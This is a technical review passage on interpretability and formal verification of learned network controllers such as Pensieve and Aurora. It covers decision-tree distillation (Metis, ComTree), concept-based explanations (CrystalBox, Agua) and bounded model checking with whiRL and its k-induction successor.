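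The test case was a routing controller based on RouteNet, a neural network that predicts delays. In one example, traffic from node 7 to node 12 could take either of two three-link routes, one through nodes 10 and 9 and the other through nodes 10 and 11. The controller chose the first, and Metis gave the link from 10 to 9 a weight of 0.878, one of the five highest in the network. The other route ended in a badly congested link, so the turn at node 10 was the choice that mattered. Meng and colleagues could not tell this reason from the weight alone and had to look at the traffic to find it. The total weight on each link was strongly correlated with the link's traffic (r = 0.81). They take this as a sign that the weights are reasonable, but it also means that an operator could get some of the same information from a traffic map.

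The weights were somewhat useful for rerouting traffic. Suppose an operator has to move traffic off its current path, perhaps because of price, and must choose between two alternatives that leave that path at different nodes. A low weight where an alternative branches off suggests that the original choice there was not critical, so the alternative may be nearly as good. In 750 comparisons, choosing the alternative with the lower weight gave the faster path 72% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. Another 19% of cases were close to the dividing line between right and wrong choices.

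### What 84% fidelity means

The 200-leaf tree chose the same bitrate as Pensieve in 84.3% of decisions. At that rate, it would differ from Pensieve on seven or eight of the test video's 49 segments in a typical viewing. Zangooei and colleagues cite the 84.3% figure as a weakness of Metis in their 2026 paper. The tree for AuTO's long transfers, which has 2,000 leaves, agreed with the original in 93.6% of decisions.

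This level of fidelity is enough to describe Pensieve's general behavior. The tree reproduced both the neglected bitrates and the alternation on the 3,000 kbps link, and its disagreements with Pensieve were usually small. But an engineer can't use the tree to find out what Pensieve will do in a particular state. Fidelity is also an average over the states that come up in the test, most of which are ordinary, so a tree could score well and still be wrong about most of the rare, extreme states that worry engineers.

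A proof about the tree does not carry over to the network. Bastani and colleagues saw this with a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle must keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. Their neural network and a 31-node tree copied from it both achieved the maximum score over 50 test games. A verification engine then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The network did not have this fault, but Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether it had others.

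Testing only the tree can also miss a fault in the original controller. *Beyond Interpretability* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Pensieve with trees copied from it, using simulated playback on several sets of traces. On traces from Norway, Pensieve and the best tree scored almost the same, at 0.92 and 0.93. On one set of Puffer traces, the tree scored 0.76 and Pensieve −0.13. Pensieve's scores on that set also varied far more than the tree's, which suggests that a few sessions went extremely badly.

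Meng and colleagues have a reasonable reply, that an operator can deploy the tree in place of Pensieve. The operator then needs to know only how well the tree performs, not whether it matches Pensieve, and can measure that performance directly.

High fidelity, meaning that a copy usually chooses the same action as the original controller, does not guarantee good performance. Bastani and colleagues prove this with an example that amounts to a corridor with a large reward behind a side door near the left end and a slightly smaller one at the right end. The original controller walks left and takes the door. A copy that always walks left agrees with it at every step except the one at the door, so it walks past and gets nothing. A copy that always walks right collects nearly the full reward, even though it disagrees with the original almost everywhere. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement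 Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports similar cases in Atari games, where one copy agreed with the original on 82.9% of actions and played badly, while another agreed on only 54.7% and played slightly better than the original.

A deployed tree is also easier to check and repair. Bastani and colleagues used their other, more realistic Pong game to measure how far the inputs could move from a given state before the tree changed its action, which took under 3 seconds per state. The same check on a neural network, using the Reluplex engine, took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. In the simplified game, they removed the fault by adding one question at the top of the tree, then proved that the new tree never loses.

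But the original purpose was to explain the network, and deploying the tree does not do that. It is also unclear how well the tree would perform outside the test, because Meng and colleagues used replayed traces. Pensieve had looked better in this kind of test than it later did on Puffer, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their trees' ability to cope with new conditions needs more study. Not every controller will convert well, either. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that trees copied from an expert perform poorly if no tree can approximate that expert closely. Meng and colleagues also rule out networks with an internal memory, because a tree uses only the current inputs.

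### Smaller trees

If the tree becomes the controller, an engineer should be able to understand and change it. Jia and colleagues doubted that existing trees were simple enough. They used Pitree, an earlier conversion tool, to produce a tree with 31 leaves and 14 inputs. It did well on slow broadband but worse than the buffer-based rule on fast 5G connections, because it was slow to move up to higher bitrates. When they edited one part of the tree to make it choose higher bitrates more readily, its score fell slightly, from 0.88 to 0.87 on broadband and from 3.81 to 3.77 on 5G. They made only one edit and had a rival tool to present, but their tree was less than a sixth the size of the one Metis made for Pensieve.

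Their own tool, ComTree, searches for every tree that copies Pensieve almost as well as the best one. It scores each tree by its error rate plus a small penalty per leaf, and keeps all those within 5% of the best score. To make the search feasible, it first discards inputs and thresholds that barely affect accuracy. Jia and colleagues examined about 160,000 trees. Nearly all had 19 to 21 leaves, and all matched Pensieve on about 91% of decisions. They matched it more often than the Metis tree did and had about a tenth as many leaves, although the two teams used different data. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) had also argued that VIPER's trees were larger than their performance required.

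A great many different trees would imitate Pensieve about equally well, which makes any single tree harder to interpret. Some inputs appeared several times in a typical tree and others in fewer than 1% of trees, so the finding that certain inputs matter is probably reliable. The order of the questions is less reliable, because a fitting algorithm that puts the last bitrate at the top has picked only one of the many possible arrangements.

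ComTree uses this freedom to choose the tree that is easiest to understand. Two large language models compare the trees in pairs, and a tree drops out when both rate it harder to follow. The winner used only three inputs: the buffer, the last bitrate and the last throughput. Jia and colleagues then had a language model adapt several trees to 5G connections. The winning tree improved the most and reached 4.16, just above the 4.12 that the cautious version of model predictive control reached. No human engineers took part in either step. The models' rankings were not very stable, as about half the candidates moved by more than 10 places out of 64 between two runs.

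### Formulas for congestion control and 5G

A tree with a fixed action at each leaf is awkward for a controller like Aurora, which can change its sending rate by any amount. In *Symbolic Distillation for Learned TCP Congestion Control*, Sharan, Zheng and colleagues (2022) extracted formulas instead. They trained a controller in the same way as Aurora and recorded its actions. A search program then built candidate rules from arithmetic, comparisons and a measure of whether a statistic is rising or falling. It kept the rules that best matched the recorded actions, altered them at random and repeated the process.

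The resulting rule is fairly easy to follow. If delay is steady and close to its minimum and almost no packets are missing, the sender speeds up. If delay starts to rise, it speeds up less. If delay is high and still rising, it slows down and sets a flag to mark that it is recovering from congestion. While the flag is on, the sender follows separate instructions, first for when delay levels off and then for when it falls. It clears the flag once conditions are stable. The flag gives the rule a simple memory that lasts beyond the recent measurements.

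On an emulated 30 Mbps link with random packet loss, the rule averaged 28.4 Mbps, compared with 27.6 for Aurora and 1.3 for Cubic. Each decision took 23 microseconds, compared with 864 for Aurora. On a link that switched between 20 and 40 Mbps every five seconds, the rule tracked the available capacity worse than Aurora did. To fix this, Sharan and colleagues trained four controllers for different network conditions, extracted a rule from each, and added a simple classifier to choose among them. This version beat Aurora on both links and took 37 microseconds per decision. Because it no longer copied a single network, its success is little evidence of how Aurora works.

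More recent work applies formulas to mobile networks, where a controller may receive hundreds of measurements. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the rules produced by Metis and ComTree become too large and fragmented for operators to understand when they use raw measurements. In their system, DeRAN, experts first name a few concepts, such as the load on a neighbouring cell, and list the measurements relevant to each. DeRAN learns to calculate a value for each concept, then fits a formula or a set of if-then rules that uses only those values. A separate safety layer corrects any action that would break the network's constraints.

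Lu and colleagues ran DeRAN on a live 5G test network. It earned 78% of the original controller's reward when dividing radio capacity among services, and 87% when deciding which cell should serve each phone. These losses are far larger than Metis's 0.6% on Pensieve, but Pensieve has only 25 inputs. On the 5G tasks, DeRAN earned more reward than the other explanation methods tested, and its rules were simpler.

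## Agua and CrystalBox: explaining decisions in an operator's terms

A decision tree describes a controller's whole policy, but an operator often has a narrower question, such as why the player just switched to low-quality video. Feature attribution is meant to answer such questions by scoring how much each input, or feature, contributed to a single decision. LIME, a widely used attribution tool, makes many slightly altered copies of the state, records the network's response to each, and fits a linear formula to the responses. Each input's score is its coefficient in that formula.

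### Scores for Pensieve's inputs

In *Cracking Open the Black Box*, Dethise, Canini and Kandula (2019) applied LIME to 6,816 of Pensieve's decisions. They ignored the signs of the scores and scaled them so that the scores for the 25 inputs added up to 1. On average, the last bitrate scored 0.377, the buffer 0.184 and the latest throughput 0.154. The next input scored 0.028. To check that the other 22 inputs mattered little, they fixed each one at its average value and ran Pensieve again. It performed almost as well.

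ComTree's chosen tree used the same three inputs six years later, so two quite different methods identified the same inputs as important. Dethise and colleagues also noticed the two bitrates that Pensieve avoids. They thought avoiding them did little harm, because on simulated constant-speed links Pensieve lost no more reward near those bitrates than elsewhere.

The scores were less helpful in showing how Pensieve uses an input. The throughput reading had little influence when it was between about 1,000 and 1,600 kbps. Dethise and colleagues suggested that the network might treat a throughput in that range as its default, but they had no way to confirm this.

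*CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2023) describes a video controller that chose medium quality in one state and high quality in another with a very similar history. LIME listed recent download times, segment sizes and the buffer as the top inputs for both states and both choices, so an operator could not learn from it why the decisions differed. Patel and colleagues expect other attribution tools to have the same problem, though LIME is the only one they tried.

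### CrystalBox: explaining an action by its consequences

CrystalBox predicts what each possible action would do to the things an operator cares about. It relies on the fact that the reward for most of these controllers is a sum of parts. For video, the parts are picture quality, changes in quality and stalls. The total reward expected after taking action a in state s therefore splits in the same way:

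Q(s, a) = Q_quality(s, a) + Q_changes(s, a) + Q_stalls(s, a).

Each part is the expected discounted sum of that component alone,

Q_c(s, a) = E[r_c(0) + γ r_c(1) + γ² r_c(2) + …],

where r_c(t) is the value of component c after t further decisions, with the controller making all the decisions after the first. The split is exact, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

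Suppose high quality would score 12 points for the picture, −1 for changes in quality and −6 for stalls, while medium quality would score 9, −1 and −1. The totals are 5 and 7, and the operator can see that the risk of stalling makes medium quality the better choice. CrystalBox explained the two similar states this way, predicting a stalling penalty for high quality in the first and none in the second.

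Nobody can calculate these totals exactly for a live connection, because they depend on future network conditions, so CrystalBox learns to predict them from examples. Software replays training traces while the controller chooses the actions, and records each part of the reward over five steps. In some replays, the software changes the first action and lets the controller choose the rest, which provides examples of actions the controller would not have chosen. A small neural network then learns to predict the recorded totals from the action and the controller's internal values for that state, without changing the controller. The five-step limit keeps the examples from being too noisy, but it could miss harm that appears later, such as when a large buffer takes more than five steps to drain.

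Patel and colleagues tested CrystalBox on Aurora and on maguro, a video controller from the Plume project that was running on Puffer. They compared it with two methods that simulate the future on a training trace, one picking the trace at random and the other picking one similar to recent conditions. CrystalBox had the lowest error for every part of the reward in both applications, including for actions the controller had not chosen. The paper shows these errors as distributions and gives no overall accuracy figure. Each prediction took less than 10 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 250 for simulation.

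The predictions can also trigger warnings. In the video test, CrystalBox detected most long stalls and drops in quality with few false alarms, while both simulation methods missed every long stall. The simulations were better at detecting large changes in quality between segments, a separate part of the reward, but they raised more false alarms. For congestion control, CrystalBox raised many false alarms about heavy packet loss when it assessed actions that Aurora had not chosen.

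Patel and colleagues also used the predictions to adjust the reward. One controller lowered the bitrate even when conditions seemed good. For each drop, they compared the predictions with those for keeping the old bitrate and noted which part of the reward differed most. With a stalling penalty of 100, it was usually the stalling part, which suggested that the penalty was too high. Controllers with penalties of 25 and 10 lowered the bitrate less often when conditions seemed good.

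These predictions explain a choice only if the controller tends to pick the action with the best expected result. Training does not guarantee this. Pensieve, for example, avoids two useful bitrates. CrystalBox could show an operator that a better action was available, but not why the network did not choose it.

### How Agua turns measurements into concepts

*Agua* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains a controller's decisions with phrases such as "rapidly depleting buffer". The team had first tried Trustee, a tool that builds on Metis and produces decision trees, on the video controller Gelato. The tree had 195 questions, or 61 after pruning, and explaining one low-bitrate decision took seven of them. Agua's explanation for the same decision was mainly "extreme network degradation". The measurements supported this, as download times had risen from one second to three before falling to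 two.

Agua is also a surrogate, but it maps the state to a fixed list of concepts and then maps those concepts to an action. A large language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) drafts the list from a survey of the field by generating the main reasons for each possible action. An operator then edits the draft, using software that flags phrases with similar meanings. The final lists have 16 concepts for video, 8 for congestion control and 10 for detecting denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic.

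Agua then labels example states with these concepts. The language model describes each state's measurements by filling in a template. A description might say that the buffer starts full, dips slightly and recovers. A text embedding model converts the description and each concept into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. Agua labels each concept's similarity to the description as low (below 0.2), medium (0.2 to 0.6) or high (above 0.6).

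Two mappings make up the surrogate:

- A small neural network takes the controller's internal values, h(x), and estimates the probability that each concept is low, medium or high. For video, this produces 16 × 3 = 48 numbers, written δ(h(x)).
- A linear formula, y = Wᵀδ(h(x)) + b, turns those numbers into a score for each action. Training adjusts W and b to match the controller's own output, with a penalty that favours using fewer concepts.

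To explain an action, Agua multiplies each concept's numbers by their weights for that action. The largest products indicate the main concepts. The absence of a concept can also count, so an explanation may cite a low level of "high network throughput". Agua then converts the products into positive shares that add up to the action's probability, so a concept that counted against the action appears as a small share instead of a negative one.

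Agua uses the language model only in training, so an occasional bad description does not directly produce a bad explanation. But the list limits what Agua can find, because it contains reasons that experts already recognise. A controller that behaves strangely, such as by avoiding a bitrate for no good reason, would still get an explanation made of sensible phrases.

### How closely Agua matches the controllers

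Patel and colleagues measured fidelity on test states they had not used to train the surrogate. The table compares Agua with the better of Trustee's two trees, full or pruned.

| Application | Original network | Trustee | Agua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Gelato | 94.9% | 98.3% |
| Congestion control | Aurora | 23.5% | 93.6% |
| Attack detection | LUCID | 99.1% | 100.0% |

LUCID is a classifier trained on labelled examples, not a controller, and its test set had only 450 examples. Replacing GPT-4o with Llama 3.3, a language model with downloadable weights, changed Agua's fidelity by less than half a percentage point.

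The large gap on Aurora is less impressive given that Trustee works from the raw measurements, while Agua starts from internal values that Aurora computes on the way to its decision. Much of the work of imitating the controller is therefore done before Agua begins. High fidelity shows that the 24 numbers for Aurora's eight concepts retain enough information to recover its action, but not that the numbers measure the concepts they are named after. When Patel and colleagues varied the length of the concept lists, very short ones did little better than always guessing the most common action, and fidelity levelled off as they added concepts. Comparing these lists with equally long lists of irrelevant concepts would have been informative.

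The explanations were fairly stable. When Patel and colleagues added about 5% noise to the inputs, roughly 90% of the top five concepts stayed the same.

### Debugging Aurora

The most detailed example of using Agua concerns Aurora, whose throughput swung widely even when the network seemed stable. Aurora adjusts its sending rate every few milliseconds, so explanations of single decisions would have been hard to follow. Patel and colleagues ran Aurora alongside other traffic, picked out the important intervals and averaged the explanations over each one.

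Throughput was steady when the concept "volatile network conditions" was absent. It fell sharply when "rapidly increasing latency" was the main concept and recovered with "decreasing packet loss". Because the network was actually stable, the researchers concluded that Aurora was misjudging latency for lack of information. They added average latency to the inputs and lengthened the history from 10 intervals to 15. They also lowered the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.000075 and increased exploration during training. The retrained controller stayed close to the link's full capacity, while the original kept oscillating.

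The diagnosis is plausible, especially since Jay and colleagues had already found that a millisecond of noise in the delay could disrupt Aurora. But this test can't confirm it, because only the input changes came from the explanation, and the training changes alone might have stabilized the controller. Retraining with one change at a time would have shown which changes were responsible.

Patel and colleagues also used concepts to choose training data for Gelato. They labelled each Puffer trace from 2021 and 2024 with its main concepts, then retrained Gelato only on the new traces whose concepts had become more common. This version learned more steadily and reached a higher score than a copy retrained on all the new traces. Plume had already improved controllers by using ordinary statistics to choose traces, so it is unclear how much the concepts added.

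### Concepts that predict an action without causing it

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that when a controller could reach the same output in several ways, Agua's explanation may not reflect the one it used. For example, when a queue fills up, latency rises and packets are soon lost. If a controller slows down only because of the lost packets, "rapidly increasing latency" would still predict its behaviour well, and a surrogate could easily attribute the slowdown to that concept. An operator who then improved the latency measurements would fix nothing.

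Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, measured this problem in aircraft control, a driving game and bird photographs, but not in networking. They replaced a neural network's internal values for one concept at a time with values from comparable inputs and recorded how much the output changed. They then calculated how much of the total change came from concepts that were present.

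In the aircraft task, an earlier concept-based method recognised one pair of concepts with 91% accuracy and the other with 98%, yet the concepts that were present accounted for only 50% of the effect on the output. Two of the four concepts are present at any time, so the share would also be 50% if all four had equal influence. In Rountree and colleagues' own network, the share was 94.5%. Its training penalises any influence from absent concepts, but the network reached 88.1% without those penalties, so most of the improvement came from its structure.

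Another result from Rountree and colleagues suggests that labeling errors could distort the explanations from Agua, whose concept labels come from a language model and a measure of text similarity. When they added 10% noise to the concept labels in the aircraft task, the share of the effect from present concepts fell from 97.3% to 71.6%. The accuracy of the concept predictions barely changed, so checking accuracy would not have revealed this drop. However, they did not test Agua, which deliberately treats some absent concepts as reasons. They also measured a new network built around the original one, so even a perfect score would not prove that the original relied on the same concepts.

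A more direct test is to remove a concept and see whether the decision changes. Canizales (2026) does this for image recognition in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. A similar test should be easy for Aurora, which has few inputs. An engineer could replay the moments when it slowed down, hold the latency inputs steady and check whether it still slowed down. Patel and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

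### Other weaknesses of concept-based models

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) reviews further problems, mostly in models that classify images. One is leakage, where a concept's score carries information unrelated to the concept. In one study the survey cites, models still reported a feature after researchers covered the part of the image that contained it. Training the concepts and the final task together can cause leakage. Agua trains its two mappings separately, which should help, but its concept scores come from the controller's internal values and could still carry unrelated information.

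The survey also questions the common assumption that concepts are independent. Agua's list of video concepts includes both "volatile network throughput" and "network volatility needing switches", which an operator would struggle to tell apart. When two concepts nearly always occur together, many ways of dividing the credit between them fit the data about equally well. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, add that simplifying a surrogate to make it readable inevitably makes it less faithful. Their evidence comes from vision models, but Agua makes a similar compromise when it favours explanations with fewer concepts.

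Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst examined Agua's own concept lists in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*. They treated each concept as a direction in the space of a model's internal values and calculated how much of the variation in those values the concepts accounted for. The concepts accounted for 13% for video, 9% for congestion control and 13% for attack detection. They attribute these low figures to the size of the space, which had 3,096 dimensions in all three cases. But the original Aurora has only 48 neurons. A space that large looks more like the output of a text embedding model, so the figures may describe Agua's labelling step rather than the controllers.

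Niedermayer and colleagues repeated the calculation with only the main dimensions of variation, keeping as many as the concepts could cover almost completely. These dimensions held about 76% of the variation for congestion control and roughly 58% to 64% for the other two applications. The researchers call the first result "substantial" and the others "moderate". This measure is a weak test of the concepts, because almost any eight directions can cover an eight-dimensional space. Eight meaningless phrases might have scored about as well as Agua's eight concepts for congestion control.

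### Whether the explanations help operators

None of these studies measured whether the explanations help operators make better decisions. The operators in the CrystalBox and Agua examples are imaginary, and the researchers made the diagnoses themselves. An earlier workshop paper on the same approach, *Toward Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Systems with Concept-Based Explanations* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2024), pointed out that fidelity does not measure usefulness in practice. That paper and *Agua* both use worked examples to show usefulness instead.

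*Agua* compares only the language model's descriptions with human ones. The researchers described 16 video states by hand, using the same template, and found that more than 72% of the top five concepts matched. They suggest a larger study with operators as future work. To show a practical benefit, that study would need to give operators a controller with a known fault and compare how often they found it using concepts, a decision tree or ordinary plots of the measurements.

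## whiRL: checking sequences of decisions in Aurora and Pensieve

A decision tree or a list of concepts can describe what a controller usually does, but it can't rule out a bad decision in an untested state. Ruling one out requires a verification engine, which can often check a single decision by a network as small as Aurora's in seconds, but most of the harm comes from repeated poor decisions.

Eliyahu and colleagues built whiRL to check runs of several decisions. *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (Kazak, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) presented its forerunner, Verily, which used the same method but only on the shortest runs, of two states. Verily proved in about a minute that Custard, an earlier congestion controller by Jay and colleagues, could not stay at one rate forever while exactly the same steady conditions kept repeating.

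### Describing the system to the tool

whiRL uses model checking, in which the engineer describes a system as a set of states and the steps between them, and a program searches for a sequence of steps that breaks a property. The description has four parts:

- The state space contains every input the network could receive, within lower and upper bounds that the engineer sets.
- The initial states are those in which a run can begin. I(x) is true if x is one of them.
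- The transition relation lists the possible steps. T(x, x′) is true if state x′ can come directly after state x, given the action the network takes in x.
- The property marks certain states as bad or good.

For Aurora, every state is an initial state, because a route can change or another sender can arrive at any moment. A Pensieve run begins when the first segment has arrived at the default bitrate, which is the second lowest, and the rest of the history is still zero.

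The transition relation is the hardest part to write, because the next state depends on the network as well as the controller. When Aurora raises its rate, packet loss may or may not follow. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore over-approximate. Where they can't describe the possible steps exactly, they include extra ones. If the engine finds no violation, the real system has none either, because the description includes every step the system can take. But a violation the engine finds may include a step that can't happen in practice.

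Aurora's transition relation is very loose. It requires only that the new history be the old one shifted by one interval, with a new entry at the end. It doesn't model link capacity, a queue or competing traffic, so it can't determine how much loss or delay a given rate would cause.

### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as Aurora failing to slow down under heavy loss. If B(x) is true for bad states, whiRL looks for states x₁ to xₖ that satisfy

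I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ [B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ)],

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Such a run starts in an initial state, takes only allowed steps and includes at least one bad state.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. A short run without a good state does not break it, because the good state might come next. whiRL therefore looks for a loop, a run with no good states whose last state is the same as an earlier one. The system could go round such a loop forever. If G(x) is true for good states and ¬ means "not", the query is

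I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ) ∧ [xₖ = x₁ ∨ … ∨ xₖ = xₖ₋₁].

This query misses any run that goes on forever without repeating a state. It also doesn't work for Pensieve, whose state includes the number of segments left. That number falls with every decision, so no state can recur. For such systems, Eliyahu and colleagues define bounded liveness, which drops the loop and looks for a long stretch without a good state:

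I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(xₗ) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ).

The engineer chooses l, which gives the controller a few decisions to adjust before the query starts to count.

All three queries cover runs of a fixed length k, so the method is called bounded model checking. Engineers start with a small k and raise it as time allows. If the engine finds no violation at k = 8, one could still exist at k = 9.

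### Joining k copies of the network

Marabou, the verification engine inside whiRL, answers queries about one network at a time. To check a run of k states, whiRL therefore places k copies of the controller side by side in a single network. For Aurora with k = 3, this network has 90 inputs, 3 outputs and 144 neurons. The input condition requires the first 30 inputs to be an initial state and each later block of 30 to be a possible successor of the block before it. The output condition describes the violation.

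The worst case grows from 2^n combinations of active and inactive ReLUs to 2^(kn), because any combination in one copy could in principle occur with any combination in the next. For Aurora, eight decisions give up to 2^384 combinations.

The sliding history makes the search much smaller, because consecutive Aurora states share nine of their ten intervals and each step adds only three new measurements. Eight states have 240 inputs in total, but only 51 can vary independently: 30 in the first state and three in each of the other seven.

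Loops narrow the search further. Suppose conditions alternate between two sets of measurements, p and q. The first history must then be p, q, p, q and so on, and the next must be q, p, q, p and so on. Each set has three measurements, so the engine needs to find only six numbers.

### What whiRL found in Aurora

Eliyahu and colleagues checked four properties under two kinds of conditions. In excellent conditions, all ten latency gradients are between −0.01 and 0.01, all ten latency ratios are between 1.00 and 1.01, and all ten sending ratios are exactly 1, which means no loss. Under heavy loss, the latency ranges are the same but every sending ratio is at least 2, so at least half the packets are lost. These inputs represent a link with a very small buffer, which drops packets instead of queuing them.

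| Conditions | Required behaviour | Type | Result | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Eventually change the rate | Liveness | No violation up to k = 10 | Seconds |
| Excellent | Eventually raise the rate | Liveness | Violated at k = 2 | Seconds |
| Heavy loss | Lower the rate at once | Safety | Violated at k = 1 | Seconds |
| Heavy loss | Eventually lower the rate | Liveness | No violation up to k = 8, then no answer | Seconds up to k = 3, minutes up to k = 6, hours up to k = 8, over 24 hours beyond that |

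The most worrying result is that Aurora may never raise its rate in excellent conditions. In the counterexample, it keeps lowering its rate until it reaches the minimum and stays there. Aurora's state contains ratios, not the rate itself, so the state can repeat exactly while the rate keeps falling. The loose description of the network does little to weaken this result, because a sender that slows down on an uncongested link will normally still measure low delay and no loss, which is all the counterexample requires.

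Aurora passed the first property, but that property is very weak. A controller violates it only if it outputs exactly 0 at every step, so one that changed its rate by a millionth each time would pass, and so would one that always slowed down.

The engine found a state in which Aurora outputs 0 and holds its rate even though loss is high and fluctuating. It found no loop of up to eight states in which Aurora would keep ignoring the loss. The state it found may be hard to reach in practice, because Aurora would have to lose at least half its packets in ten consecutive intervals while delay stayed within 1% of its minimum. whiRL accepts any state as a starting point, so it does not check whether Aurora's own earlier decisions could have led there.

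Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are fairly arbitrary. The thresholds are also strict, since on a link with a minimum latency of 50 ms, a latency ratio of 1.01 allows only half a millisecond of extra delay. Jay and colleagues had found about a millisecond of processing noise in their tests, enough to put an otherwise perfect link outside the "excellent" range. Widening the ranges would not remove the counterexamples but might produce new ones for the properties that passed.

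### What whiRL found in Pensieve

Both Pensieve properties concern the start of a short video. One requires that if the buffer always holds at least 4 seconds and every past segment arrived in under 4 seconds, Pensieve eventually chooses a quality above the lowest. The engine found violations for every k from 2 to 8. At k = 8, the counterexample is a 36-second video in which every segment after the first arrives at the lowest quality.

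The other property covers a slow connection, on which the buffer holds only one 4-second segment and every past segment took longer than 4 seconds to arrive. Pensieve should eventually choose only the lowest quality. The engine found no violation for any k from 2 to 8, taking from a few seconds at k = 2 to about an hour at k = 8.

Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the reward, which penalises rebuffering heavily and gives too little incentive to use spare capacity.

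The "good" connection in the first property can be slow. If a 4-second segment at 300 kbps takes 3.9 seconds to arrive, the link carries only about 310 kbps, and the lowest quality is the right choice. Eliyahu and colleagues report that in the counterexamples they found, the inputs did show that a higher quality was possible. Still, 36 seconds of poor picture is a mild failure, and these short runs can't show whether the poor picture would continue through a whole film.

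In Pensieve's inputs, throughput multiplied by download time should equal the segment size, but Marabou handles only linear relations and combinations of them, not the product of two inputs. Kazak and colleagues had worked around this by fixing the download times and running 160 separate queries per property, each taking about 40 seconds. Eliyahu and colleagues also fixed one of the two quantities, so their results cover only the values they chose.

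The earlier Verily queries had found that Pensieve sometimes chose too high a quality and sometimes too low. When the buffer was nearly empty and recent downloads had been slow, it did not always choose the lowest quality, as it should have. The other queries covered cases where one segment was left, the buffer was fairly full and recent high-definition downloads had been quick. In 55 of the counterexamples, Pensieve chose the lowest quality when it should have chosen the highest. Verily checked isolated states, while whiRL checked runs from the start of a video, so Pensieve could fail Verily's slow-connection test and still pass whiRL's.

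### Checks during training

Eliyahu and colleagues also tried verification as an acceptance test, running the same queries at intervals during training. Over Aurora's seven training episodes, the two properties that the finished network satisfied already held after the first episode, and the other two never held. Pensieve, trained for ten episodes, also satisfied its slow-connection property very early.

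More training of the same kind therefore looks unlikely to fix the failures, though the evidence is only a few episodes for each controller. Eliyahu and colleagues think that large penalties quickly teach a network to avoid particular bad outcomes, but that it may never learn behaviour the reward encourages only weakly. If so, the engineer would do better to change the reward or add a hand-written rule that overrides the network in the states where it fails.

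### Which controllers the results describe

whiRL did not check the published controllers exactly as they were. The Aurora it checked was the retrained ReLU version, and Eliyahu and colleagues also trained a version of Pensieve that always takes the bitrate with the highest value instead of picking one by probability. This change could matter for the counterexample on a good connection, because a controller that picked at random would sometimes leave the lowest quality by chance.

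Their paper carries a disclaimer that the negative results "should be taken with a grain of salt". One reason is that they checked these altered versions. Another is that some of the systems already have rules that override the network when it might act badly, and whiRL checked the network alone. The results also depend on the training data and the length of training. Eliyahu and colleagues do not suggest that the controllers could never satisfy the properties. Their aim was to show that engineers can find out whether a given controller does. (They also applied whiRL to the job scheduler DeepRM, which failed three of four properties.)

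### whiRL 2.0: proofs for runs of any length

A congestion controller may make thousands of decisions on one connection, so a guarantee for eight is of limited use. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended whiRL to look for proofs that hold for runs of any length. Their main technique, k-induction, removes the initial state from the query:

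T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ).

To prove a liveness property, whiRL checks whether k consecutive states can all fail to be good, starting from any state. If this is impossible for k = 2, at least one of any two consecutive states must be good, which proves the property for infinite runs. If it is possible, the property may still hold, because the system might never reach the first of those states or might recover one step later. whiRL then tries a larger k.

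whiRL 2.0 alternates between the two methods. At each k, it uses bounded model checking to look for a violation and k-induction to look for a proof. It stops when one of them succeeds or time runs out.

Amir and colleagues proved that under heavy loss, Aurora eventually lowers its rate. The proof succeeded at k = 5, meaning that Aurora must lower its rate at least once in any five consecutive decisions under those conditions, and took about 4.5 hours. The first version of whiRL had run for 24 hours at k = 9 without an answer, and even if it had found no violation, the result would have covered only loops of up to nine states.

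The later paper also reports a proof, found within seconds at k = 2, that Aurora eventually raises its rate in excellent conditions. This contradicts the first version of whiRL, which had found a loop in which Aurora keeps slowing down. Any such loop contains two consecutive states in which the rate does not rise, so the k-induction query would have found them if both papers had used the same network and the same ranges.

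Amir and colleagues write that they proved the property as originally formulated, and they do not explain the discrepancy. The most likely reason is that they checked a different network. They describe an Aurora with a single layer of 48 ReLUs, whereas the published design has layers of 32 and 16. They also write the width of the latency ranges as ε, without giving its value in the statement of the property. Engineers should rerun a proof on the exact network they will deploy, because retraining may change the answer.

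The Pensieve proof is also narrower than it first appears. Amir and colleagues report that they proved the slow-connection property at k = 1 in about 20 minutes. According to their appendix, the proof assumes that the buffer holds 4 seconds, the last segment came at the second-lowest bitrate, and all eight past downloads took the same time. It covers download times from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1. Under those conditions, Pensieve does not choose the highest bitrate. The first whiRL paper counted any choice above the lowest quality as bad, so the newer property allows choices that the original was meant to prevent.

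### Invariants and bounds on a single decision

An invariant can remove the need to follow long runs. It divides the states into two groups, with no step from the first to the second. If every initial state is in the first group and every bad state is in the second, the system can never reach a bad state. No algorithm can find a suitable invariant in every case, so in whiRL 2.0 the engineer chooses the kind of bound to look for, and the tool then adjusts that bound by binary search.

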